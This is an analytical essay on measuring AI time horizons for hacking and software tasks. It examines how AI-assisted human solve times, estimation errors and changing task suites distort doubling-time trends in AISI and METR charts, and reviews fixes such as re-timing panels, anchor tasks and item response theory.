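No single date applies to every label, because AI use affects different labels at different rates. At the 2026 company contest, Hack The Box counted 93 designated agent accounts, which submitted 4.2% of all flags, but 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one such account. These counts could overstate AI use, since only 46 of the accounts were active, or understate it, since a player who gets a flag from a chatbot can submit it from an ordinary account. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, only 31% of the 29 competitors surveyed reported no experience of using AI in their work. The study's human solve times come from the same survey, so they may also include AI help.

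The lognormal model shows why uneven AI use matters. Suppose 831 teams attempt a challenge, their unaided times have a spread of 1, and AI halves the time of any team that uses it.

| Teams using AI | Chance that an AI user is first | First solve time falls by | Median time falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | About 90% | 40% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When only one team in ten uses AI, almost half of all first solves are AI-assisted, but the median solve time has hardly changed. The table is based on the assumption that AI users are spread evenly across the field. If they are concentrated among the leading teams, as at the company contest, first solve times will stop reflecting unaided work even sooner. Medians can fail to show the change when they include newly successful teams, as in the NeuroGrid example.

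The evidence supports a different default for each period.

- **Before November 2022**, evaluators can treat open-contest times as free of chatbot help. These times still reflect the tools and write-ups of their day. Cybench's four tasks from SekaiCTF 2022 belong to this period.
- **Between then and late 2025**, the answer depends on the task. Since models in the 2024 Cybench tests solved nothing above the 11-minute mark without hints, AI is unlikely to have produced the longer times from 2023 and early 2024 by itself, though it may have written some of the players' code. Times from quick challenges are less certain, and so are all times from 2025, when agents began to win places on human scoreboards.
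- **From 2026**, evaluators should assume that times from open online contests include AI help unless someone supervised the players. A rule against AI isn't enough, because organisers can rarely see how a remote team found a flag.

These defaults cover only whether a time is unaided, not how far off it is. A first solve from 2026 may come from a person who used no AI, and on a challenge that AI handles badly, the solve time may be close to what the same person would have needed in 2022. An evaluator can't tell from the contest log whether a solve came from such a person or from a hundred agents running in parallel. To use either time as a label, the evaluator needs a record of the model, its budget and the work the person did.

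## How errors in the labels change a trend line

Errors in the labels may move a whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, which leaves the growth rate unchanged, or they may tilt or bend the line. The effect depends on how the errors vary between short and long tasks, and from year to year.

Suppose correct labels would give the leading model a time horizon of *H*₀ at the start of a chart, and that this horizon doubles every *D* months. After *m* months,

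$$\log_2 H = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{m}{D}$$

On a logarithmic chart this is a straight line with slope 1/*D*, so any label error that changes the slope also changes the doubling time.

### The same error on every label

If an evaluator's experts all work slowly, every label may be *c* times as long as it should be. The models still solve the same tasks, so their measured horizon is *cH*:

$$\log_2 (cH) = \log_2 c + \log_2 H_0 + \frac{m}{D}$$

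The error adds a constant and leaves the slope alone, so a doubling time of 5 months still reads as 5 months.

Multiplying every label by the same factor *c* leaves the growth rate unchanged but shifts the date at which models pass a given horizon by *D* log₂ *c* months, where *D* is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, labels that are twice as long as they should be make models appear to reach an eight-hour horizon 4.7 months early. A forecast of when AI will manage a day of expert work therefore depends on *c*.

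*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's software results under different assumptions about the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 5.6 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

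### Errors that grow with task length

Labels can also be about right for short tasks and increasingly wrong for long ones. A simple way to describe this is a power law, in which a task with true time *T* gets the label

$$L = c\,T^{\,b}$$

If *b* is 1, this is the constant error again. If *b* is more than 1, the labels stretch the scale, and if it is less than 1, they compress it. A model's measured horizon becomes *cH* to the power *b*, with only *H* raised to the power, so

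$$\log_2 (cH^{\,b}) = \log_2 c + b\log_2 H_0 + \frac{b}{D}\,m$$

The slope is now *b*/*D*, so the measured doubling time is *D*/*b*. The table shows two examples in which the labels are correct for 15-minute tasks.

| | Correct labels (*b* = 1) | Stretched (*b* = 1.25) | Compressed (*b* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of a 15-minute task | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Label of a 1-hour task | 1 h | 1 h 25 min | 45 min |
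| Label of an 8-hour task | 8 h | 19 h | 4 h |
| Measured doubling time, if the true one is 5 months | 5 months | 4 months | 6.25 months |

Experts who estimate how long a big job would take without doing it may be too pessimistic, which would stretch the scale. Hiring stronger experts for harder tasks compresses it, because the labels for those tasks then come from faster people. ErnestScribbler calls this the only bias that could change METR's doubling time and can't be tested with the available data. Median contest times are also likely to compress the scale, since only the best teams finish the hardest challenges.

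The error may start partway along the scale instead. Suppose the labels are correct up to one hour and stretched by *b* = 1.25 beyond that. A steady doubling time of 5 months would appear as 5 months until the models reached a one-hour horizon and as 4 months afterwards. The chart would show AI progress speeding up, but only because of the change in label quality.

Even perfectly accurate human times can distort a trend line, because human time may not convert evenly into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the successes and failures of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for them, then compared the results with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs much less improvement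 to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This doesn't overturn METR's trend, because when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of the models' ability and plotted them directly, the points almost matched METR's published horizons. But it's risky to draw strong conclusions from a few points within the flat stretch. Their result is for software tasks, so hacking tasks may not have a flat stretch, or may have one in a different place.

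### Why random errors don't cancel

Even if overestimates and underestimates balance out across a suite, the longest labels will tend to belong to tasks whose times the evaluator overestimated. A model that solves several "20-hour" tasks may really have solved tasks that take a person 10 or 15 hours.

The size of the effect depends on how large the errors are compared with the range of the suite. Suppose the logarithms of the true times follow a bell curve with standard deviation *S*, and the errors in the logarithms follow another with standard deviation *s*. For the 50% horizon, the noise then acts roughly like a stretched scale with

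$$b = 1 + \frac{s^2}{S^2}$$

METR measured *s* in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) by comparing estimates with successful timed attempts on tasks that had both. It found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true time, which corresponds to an *s* of 1.05 in natural logarithms. Single timed attempts were somewhat more accurate, with 80% within a factor of 3. If all the labels were estimates and *S* were 2, *b* would be 1.28, and a true doubling time of 5 months would appear to be 3.9 months. If *S* were 3, it would appear to be 4.5 months.

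METR's own suite is less affected by this. Its tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, so *S* is large, and most of its labels come from timed attempts. METR simulated the effect by adding extra noise to the labels and extrapolating back to a noise-free suite. The noise made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Correcting for it would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the analysis, by perhaps 25 to 40%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. A cut of a third at the newest point would remove about 0.6 of a doubling from the end of the line. That hardly matters for a trend over several years, but it matters more for one that covers only 16 months, which may contain just three or four doublings.

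### Timing the same tasks again

An evaluator could try to keep labels current by timing people on the same tasks every year. If people's times halve every *K* months, a task that started with the label *T* has the label *T* · 2^(−*m*/*K*) after *m* months. The horizon shrinks by the same factor:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{measured}} = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{m}{D_{\text{fixed}}} - \frac{m}{K}$$

so the doubling times are related by

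$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{D_{\text{fixed}}} - \frac{1}{K}$$

Hack The Box's company contest gives a rough estimate of *K*, although it measures solve times from the start of the event and its challenges change every year. The median solve time fell by a factor of 1.89 between 2024 and 2026, so *K* is about 26 months. A doubling time of 4.7 months on fixed labels would then appear to be about 5.7 months. Other values of *K* give very different results.

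| Human times halve every | Where the figure comes from | 4.7 months on fixed labels becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 46 months | First solves on Hack The Box machines, 2017 to 2025 | 5.2 months |
| 26 months | Hack The Box's company contest, 2024 to 2026 | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | Invented | 7.7 months |
| 4.7 months | Invented | A flat line |
| 4 months | First solves on picoCTF's hard challenges, 2025 to 2026 | A horizon that halves every 27 months |

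People would have to become twice as fast every 4.7 months to flatten the trend, which is far quicker than the long Hack The Box records suggest. But first solves on picoCTF's hard challenges became eight times faster in one year, probably mainly because of AI. If the people being timed use the latest AI agents, a horizon recalculated from their times compares a model with a person who has a similar model. That horizon can fall even while AI improves quickly, because the same improvement shortens the human times.

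Slower trends are also more sensitive to label errors. With *K* at 26 months, a doubling time of 8 months becomes 11.6 months, an increase of 45%, while the 4.7-month doubling time increases by about 22%.

The formula doesn't apply to a frozen suite, whose labels never change. If the evaluators set all the labels in 2024, the suite's trend line shows how quickly AI is improving in units of 2024 human work, and the slope stays the same even if humans work faster in 2026.

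Many real suites mix labels from different years, because evaluators add long tasks once models have mastered the short ones. Suppose an evaluator times the short tasks in 2024 and the long ones in 2026, with *K* at 26 months. The labels on the long tasks will be about 1.9 times too short by 2024 standards. A chart that should rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 23.5 months, or five doublings at 4.7 months each, will end at about 4 hours 13 minutes instead. The measured doubling time is 5.8 months, almost the same as in the re-timed suite, but here the slowdown is temporary. The doubling time returns to 4.7 months once the leading models' horizons depend only on the long tasks, and a reader might think that AI progress had stalled and recovered.

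### AISI's trend before April 2026

These cases apply to the chart that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2026, which plots 80% horizons and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024.

AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It has only a few timings for its six tasks of eight hours or more, so an error that affects estimates but not timings will affect long tasks most and change *b*. If timed and estimated tasks were mixed evenly along the scale, a uniform bias in the estimates would shift the line without tilting it.

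A short trend is sensitive to label errors that differ between its two ends. The period from late 2024 to February 2026 is about 16 months, or 3.4 doublings at 4.7 months each. If the labels that set the newest horizons were too long by a factor of two relative to those that set the oldest, one of those doublings would come from the labels, and the correct doubling time would be 6.7 months. If they were too short by the same factor, it would be 3.6 months. A twofold difference is plausible when most labels are estimates, though averaging over many tasks should make it smaller if the experts' errors are independent.

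The labels on the six longest tasks probably had little influence on the 4.7-month figure. At that rate, a model five months newer than Sonnet 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of only about half an hour, so the trend depends mostly on tasks much shorter than eight hours. Errors in the longest labels matter more for models released afterwards. If AISI's estimates are as noisy as METR's and the errors are independent, the average of six task labels will still typically be off by a factor of about 1.5.

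Long estimates are uncertain, as AISI's own publications show. AISI has put the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network at 14 hours of expert work, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at roughly 20 hours. The difference is about half a doubling, or 2.4 months at the February rate. It doesn't affect the chart, because AISI excludes such simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, from its horizon estimates.

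Label errors are unlikely to explain the revision from 8 months to 4.7. They could produce it alone only if *b* were 1.7, so that a tenfold increase in true time appeared as a fiftyfold increase in the labels. Newly released models and the choice of starting date are more likely causes.

The suite may not have been completely frozen. By July 2026 AISI had 96 narrow tasks and used a subset of 70 to allow comparisons with older results, which suggests that it added some tasks later. If experts had labelled the tasks at the top of the trend a year later than those at the bottom, and human times halved every 26 months, the correct doubling time would be about 4.1 months instead of 4.7, so the chart would understate progress.

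AISI's constant limit of 2.5 million tokens per task also makes the measured doubling time longer than it would be if every model had as many tokens as it could use. AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so the limit holds them back more than older models.

### What leaving out a model tests

AISI refitted its trend leaving out one model at a time, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 excluded throughout. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is evidence that no single model's unusually high or low result produced the trend, a reasonable concern with so few models.

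The check can't detect wrong labels, because the remaining models' horizons still depend on those labels. On the stretched scale with *b* = 1.25, a true doubling time of 5 months appears as 4 months. Every model's point lies on the same 4-month line, so removing any one model doesn't change the estimate. The range would be 4.0 to 4.0 months, which excludes the true value.

AISI also resampled its tasks and runs 1,000 times to draw the bands around each model's horizon. The bands show how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. They also don't reflect errors that the labels share, because every resample uses the same labels. If experts overestimated the length of every long task by 50%, those labels would still be 50% too high in every resample.

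Testing how much the trend depends on the labels requires changing them. AISI could refit the trend using only the timed tasks, or lengthen and shorten the estimated times by plausible amounts, as ErnestScribbler did for METR's data. If the doubling time stayed near 4.7 months whether the labels above one hour were halved or doubled, that would be a much better reason to trust it than the reported range of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

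### When models reach the top of the scale

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI doesn't claim to know whether the two models represent a one-off jump or a faster trend.

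That question can't be answered with this suite, because a horizon can't be located without failures to fit. These models' success rates stay above 80% on every group of tasks in the suite, whose longest task takes 12 hours. A model that solves 80% of 12-hour tasks in general would still solve six out of six about 26% of the time, and a model that solves 61% would do so about 5% of the time. Perfect results on six tasks are therefore compatible with an 80% horizon of around 12 hours, or one several times longer.

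Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Ten attempts at each of six tasks therefore provide about as much evidence as a number of independent observations much closer to six than to sixty.

Beyond the length of the longest task, the assumed shape of the curve determines the estimated horizon. The Decoder describes a vertical axis that extends to four days, eight times as long as AISI's longest task. Near this limit, the results can be odd. When METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. The fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on easy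 tasks, so it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that an 80% horizon is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second definition gives a shorter horizon, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than very easy ones raise it. The two definitions agree at 50%. Noisy labels widen the gap at 80% by putting tasks of different true lengths under the same label. If long tasks have noisier labels than short ones, as seems likely in AISI's suite, the gap will grow as models improve.

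Results from December 2026 add evidence of progress but no new point for the chart. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges. AISI planted no route for the models to follow, but a mistake in the network's setup made protected machines easier to reach than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the rate of progress since April "striking".

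GPT-6.2 Astra ran for a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. Plotting this as a time horizon would be a mistake, because a horizon is the time people would need. It would also rank GPT-6 Astra higher for being slower, since that model took a median of 42.6 hours. To place the result on the chart, AISI would need to know how long Zero Energy takes people and have enough similar tasks on which the models sometimes fail.

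### How much agreement with METR proves

AISI supports its 4.7-month doubling time by comparing it with the one it calculated from METR's software results, which is 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. These figures are close to AISI's, although the two organisations used different task suites and timed different people.

The agreement makes it less likely that one suite's labels have a large error and the other's don't. If AISI's labels had a *b* of 1.7 and METR's were correct, hacking ability would really be doubling every 8 months, and AISI's figure would match METR's only by coincidence. Agreement between slopes doesn't check *c*, because either organisation's labels could be three times too long without changing its doubling time.

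Comparing the two trends also would not reveal an error they share. Both organisations rely heavily on estimates for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed successful human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, the version of its suite released in January. If experts in both fields overestimate how long such tasks take, both trends will be too steep. The domains also overlap, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

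Software and hacking ability also need not improve at the same rate. If hacking ability doubled every 6 months and AISI's labels stretched the scale by a factor of 1.28, AISI would still measure a doubling time of 4.7 months, and the agreement with the software trend would result from the labeling error.

METR's revisions in January show how much a trend line's slope can depend on the task suite. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 tasks, including 26 whose human time estimates it updated. It then remeasured 14 of its earlier 33 models.

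| | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |
| 50% horizon, GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| 50% horizon, GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Older models' horizons became shorter and newer models' became longer, as they would if the new suite stretched the scale. A *b* of about 1.25 would produce the change in doubling time. METR thinks this happened mainly because the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, not because it had timed the old ones wrongly. Either way, the growth rate on the chart changed by a fifth although the models themselves did not change. A little of the change may come from the two fits using slightly different sets of models.

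In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut lowers the end of the trend line by about a third of a doubling, which slows the trend slightly and partly offsets January's increase.

METR's doubling time of 4.2 months and AISI's of 4.7 differ by about 12%, while METR's own estimate moved by about 20% when it changed its suite. The two figures are therefore closer than the method can guarantee, and the next revision of either suite could easily widen the gap. The agreement also depends on which METR figure is used. METR's estimate of 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024 is for the 50% horizon, covers a period that starts earlier, and predates the March correction. AISI was right to compare 80% horizons over nearly the same period, which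 removes some of these differences. The comparison supports a doubling time of several months for both kinds of work, but it can't establish which is shorter.

It supports even less for the period after April 2026, because METR and AISI reached the top of their scales at the same time. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Because both suites ran out of difficult tasks at the same model, neither can confirm the other's evidence of an acceleration.

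METR has since changed its tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks are needed to measure the newest models, but most of the scale above 16 hours will then depend on labels METR added in 2026. Running the 2024 and 2025 models on the new tasks would show how much of any change in slope comes from the change of suite, though those models may fail nearly all of the longest tasks.

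## Ways to keep the scale fixed

Evaluators who keep adding harder tasks also need new difficulty labels, but they can measure how the new labels relate to the old ones. Most methods rely on something two sets of tasks share, such as the people who attempted them, a few identical tasks, or the AI models tested on both. Some evaluators replace human time with another measure of difficulty.

### One panel for every suite

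The most direct remedy is to recruit one group of security professionals and time them on a sample of tasks from each suite, with the same timing rules and permitted tools throughout. For each sampled task, the evaluator divides the group's time by the time originally assigned to the task. The geometric mean of a suite's ratios gives a conversion factor for all its tasks, including those the group did not attempt.

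Suppose suite A uses first solve times and suite B uses experts' estimates. The panel takes 4 times as long as suite A's labels and 0.8 times as long as suite B's. A 60-minute label is then corrected to 240 minutes in suite A and 48 minutes in suite B. Two tasks with the same original label therefore differ by a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, which is about 13 months of AI progress at the 5.7-month doubling time from the Lyptus study.

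The panel doesn't have to be typical for this comparison to work. If its members were half as fast, the two tasks would take them 480 and 96 minutes, which is still a ratio of five to one. Uneven skills are a bigger problem. A panel of web specialists would be slow at cryptography, so a suite with a lot of cryptography would get time labels that are too long relative to those of other suites.

The factor of 4 is also only an estimate. If the ratio of panel time to label varies between tasks with a spread (*σ*) of 1, re-timing ten tasks gives a 95% range of about 2.2 to 7.4, and re-timing forty narrows it to 2.9 to 5.5. If three people each spend three hours on each of the forty tasks, the work takes 360 hours and costs $36,000 per suite at $100 an hour. Even then, the factor corrects only the suite's average, not the errors in individual labels.

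Lyptus's ten security professionals came closest to such a panel. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, reuses some of their times. Only 36 of the 127 terminal-command tasks it takes from CyBashBench have real timings, even though short commands are the quickest tasks to time. The human times range from one second to six minutes, whereas Peters's original estimates for this collection stopped at 30 seconds. Unless the slowest tasks are new, the experts' figures increased at least one task's labeled time by a factor of 12 or more.

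Long tasks cause a different problem, because some of the panel will fail them. If a tester gives up after eight hours, the evaluator should record the time as "more than eight hours" instead of dropping the attempt, and analyze the times with the methods medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Re-timing also changes the year that every label refers to. A 2026 panel can put suites from 2022 and 2025 on one scale, but that scale measures how long the tasks take people in 2026 and can't show how long the older tasks took people when they were new.

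### Repeating the same tasks each year

To measure drift, an evaluator can set aside some anchor tasks and give them unchanged to new people each year. The people have to be new because anyone who has solved a task once will solve it much faster the second time. The evaluator recruits by the same criteria every year and records which tools people may use. A randomly chosen half of the group works without AI, and the other half uses a named model with a fixed budget.

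Suppose the anchor tasks took people an hour in 2024 without AI. In 2026, the group without AI takes 50 minutes and the group with AI takes 15. A new task that takes people 100 minutes without AI in 2026 would be labeled 120 minutes on the 2024 scale. If the evaluator had only AI-assisted times for the new task, they would have to multiply those times by 4, which is right only if AI speeds up that task as much as it does the anchors.

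Researchers can't detect slow drift with small groups. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* reports that experts took a mean of 0.62 hours on the CorpoFeed challenge, with a standard deviation of 0.53, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.74 in the natural log of their times. With that spread and 20 people a year, a comparison between two years on one task is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 either way. A decline of 16.5% a year, as in first solves on Hack The Box machines, would be undetectable after one year but probably detectable after four, when times would have halved. Adding tasks for the same 20 people helps less than adding people, because someone quick at one task tends to be quick at the others.

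The RAND trial could be the start of such a series. Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026, so the dates and the AI rules are on record. A later trial could give the same challenges to similar people. The challenges may no longer be much use for ranking AI models, since newer agents solve all of them and RAND thinks CTFs may be approaching saturation, but they could still measure how well people do without AI.

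Anchor tasks become less reliable once their solutions are public. If a participant posts a write-up in 2025, the 2026 group may finish faster because some of them have read it, and the evaluator would mistake this for a gain in skill. Supervisors can't prevent this by blocking web searches during the session, because those participants read the write-up beforehand.

Tasks become less useful for measuring difficulty once they appear in AI models' training data, because they get easier for the models and for people who use them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested this on a set of security logs and questions that the software company Splunk published in 2017. Some models answered many of the questions correctly even without tools to search the logs. The number of correct answers varied a lot between models, so prior exposure to a task can change models' rankings as well as their scores. These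 questions were about investigating attacks rather than carrying them out, but old CTF challenges with published write-ups can have the same problem.

Anchor tasks degrade more slowly if they are kept private, and replacing some of them every year limits the effect of those that do degrade. An evaluator with 30 tasks might retire ten each year and add ten, leaving 20 shared tasks for converting one year's scale to the next. However, the errors in these conversions accumulate. If each yearly conversion is uncertain by about 20%, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty after five conversions is about 50%.

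### Linking suites through the models that took both

Item response theory (IRT), the exam designers' method from which METR adapted its time horizons, can put tasks on one scale without timing anyone. Where METR takes each task's difficulty from human time, full IRT estimates it from the models' successes and failures, together with their abilities. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that model *j* solves task *i* is

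$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - d_i)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty, both in the same units. When they are equal, the chance of success is one half. *a* measures how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. A model one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if *a* is 1 and 95% of the time if *a* is 3. Software estimates the values that best fit all the results.

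The scale has no natural zero or unit, so fitting two suites separately will produce numbers that don't match. Results from models tested on both suites can be used to convert one set of numbers to the other.

| | Scale of suite X | Scale of suite Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0 | −3 |
| Model N | 2 | −2 |
| A task from suite Y | ? | −1 |

The models are two units apart on X's scale and one unit apart on Y's, so the conversion doubles Y's numbers and then adds 6. The task therefore has a difficulty of 4 on X's scale. With only model M in common, an evaluator could line up the scales at one point but wouldn't know how large one scale's unit is relative to the other's. If the two scales' units were the same size, the same task would be at 2 instead of 4. A reliable link needs more than two shared models, because each model's ability is an estimate and some models are unusually good at one kind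 of task.

Human teams that entered two contests could link them in the same way, because contest organisers know which team solved which challenge. This would work best for contests held close together, before the teams change their members and tools.

### From model results to human minutes

IRT gives difficulties in abstract units, which *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) converted into human time. It used models' successes and failures on tasks from five sources: METR's original 170 tasks, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations). Each model had attempted only some of the tasks, and the results covered 51% of the possible model-task pairs.

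After fitting the two-parameter formula to all the data, they compared the difficulty of METR's tasks with METR's human times. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty (R² of 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They then used this line to predict human times for the other tasks.

On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the first solve time, which was better than the alternatives tested. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, asked to estimate the times from task descriptions, ranked the tasks sensibly but overestimated how long they took. A simpler formula based on each task's success rate gave times that were much too short.

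The R² for Cybench was only 0.45, which seems inconsistent with such accurate predictions. Cybench's times span a factor of 747, and if nearly all predictions over that range were within a factor of two, R² should be above 0.9. Perhaps a few predictions were wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, or the tested tasks covered a much narrower range. The second explanation is plausible because Liu and colleagues left out every task that no model had solved. IRT can't estimate the difficulty of such a task, since the results show only that it was too hard for the best model. Evaluators of new models most need difficulty labels for these tasks.

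The agreement is also with first solve times, whereas METR timed individuals who knew the subject but hadn't seen the task. If a panel of professionals took four times as long as Cybench's labels, as in the example above, BRIDGE's predictions would be about four times too short. Hacking challenges would then be easier for models than software tasks that take humans the same time, perhaps partly because the models had seen the published solutions. Ruling this out would require a timed panel.

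Only one of the nine models with Cybench results, GPT-4o, also has results on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks are linked mostly through SWE-bench Verified, which shares six models with METR's tasks and seven with Cybench. The predicted times for hacking challenges therefore depend heavily on how well models repair software.

Liu and colleagues tested whether gaps in the table matter by deleting results at random and refitting the formula. Even with 70% of the results deleted, the ranking of tasks by difficulty hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). But random deletion is a mild test because it removes some results from every part of the table, while the real table is missing whole blocks. Deleting GPT-4o's Cybench results, or all the results from SWE-bench Verified, would be a better test of the hacking predictions.

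BRIDGE also produces a doubling time of about six months for the 50% horizon, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. Liu and colleagues call this independent validation, but they used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes, so if METR's labels stretch the scale, the same error will carry over to BRIDGE's.

### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to average benchmark scores instead of single tasks. Each benchmark gets one difficulty and one slope, and each model gets one ability. The data, from Epoch AI's collection, covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Since many organisations publish only averages, this approach can use results that task-by-task IRT can't.

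However, Cybench is the only hacking benchmark among the 38. The ability score therefore describes a model's general performance, and would barely reflect it if a model were much better at hacking than at everything else. The method can compare Cybench with a mathematics test, but it can't show whether a 60-minute Cybench task is harder than a 60-minute task from another contest.

Ho and colleagues also converted ability into METR's time horizons. They fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models that had both an ability estimate and a time horizon, and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Leading models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, which under this conversion means their time horizons doubled about every four months. Limited overlap was again the main constraint, since 20 of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data.

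New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a very hard benchmark and an extremely hard one produce almost the same results, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. When they tested it on simulated data, the method usually detected a sudden acceleration within a few months, but it also produced false alarms in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had no acceleration.

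### Can model results stand in for people?

Critics can object that difficulty labels inferred from AI results are circular, because the evaluator uses models to set the difficulty and then uses that difficulty to measure models.

The objection is correct for human drift. Suppose people become twice as fast at every task between 2024 and 2026. The models' successes and failures stay the same, so IRT gives the same difficulties, and a conversion based on 2024 times gives the same minutes. The labels stay in 2024 units, as in a frozen suite, and researchers can't tell from AI data alone that the work now takes people half as long.

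BRIDGE can also misestimate how long people need for tasks that suit models and people differently. If a challenge takes people four hours but models solve it as often as they solve half-hour tasks, BRIDGE will predict about half an hour. In the hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied, inferred times would be too short for the cryptography challenge at which agents outdid people, and too long for reverse engineering.

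Using such times to calculate a horizon would hide some of the improvement the chart is supposed to show. If a new generation of models became unusually good at hacking, the fit could account for part of their success by lowering the estimated difficulty of the hacking tasks. The predicted human times for those tasks would then fall, and the measured horizon would rise less than it should.

The objection applies only partly to BRIDGE, because METR's human times don't come from model results and the comparison with Cybench could have counted against the method. BRIDGE is a reasonable way to estimate missing human times in a suite where a good sample of tasks already has them. Evaluators still have to time people on new kinds of tasks, and on the same tasks a few years later.

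### Counting steps or dollars

The UK AI Security Institute's attack ranges measure progress without relying on human completion times. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI scores The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Folkerts and colleagues introduced in 2026. An agent has to steal data from a protected database, and the designers grouped the steps into nine milestones. Each model gets five runs and up to 100 million tokens. The score rises with each milestone, so it can show progress long before any model completes the attack.

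AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview has since completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 has completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the gap between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance.

A step count doesn't drift as people get faster, but its units are uneven. One step may be a quick network scan and another difficult reverse engineering, so completing 16 of 32 steps need not be half the work. The order of the steps also affects the score. An agent that could do every step except the eighth would score seven, while a weaker agent that could do only the first 20 would score 20. A step on one range also has no fixed relation to a step on another, so scores from different ranges aren't directly comparable.

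Cost is easier to compare across tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* reports the cost per solved Cybench challenge, using 39 challenges with three runs each. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10.

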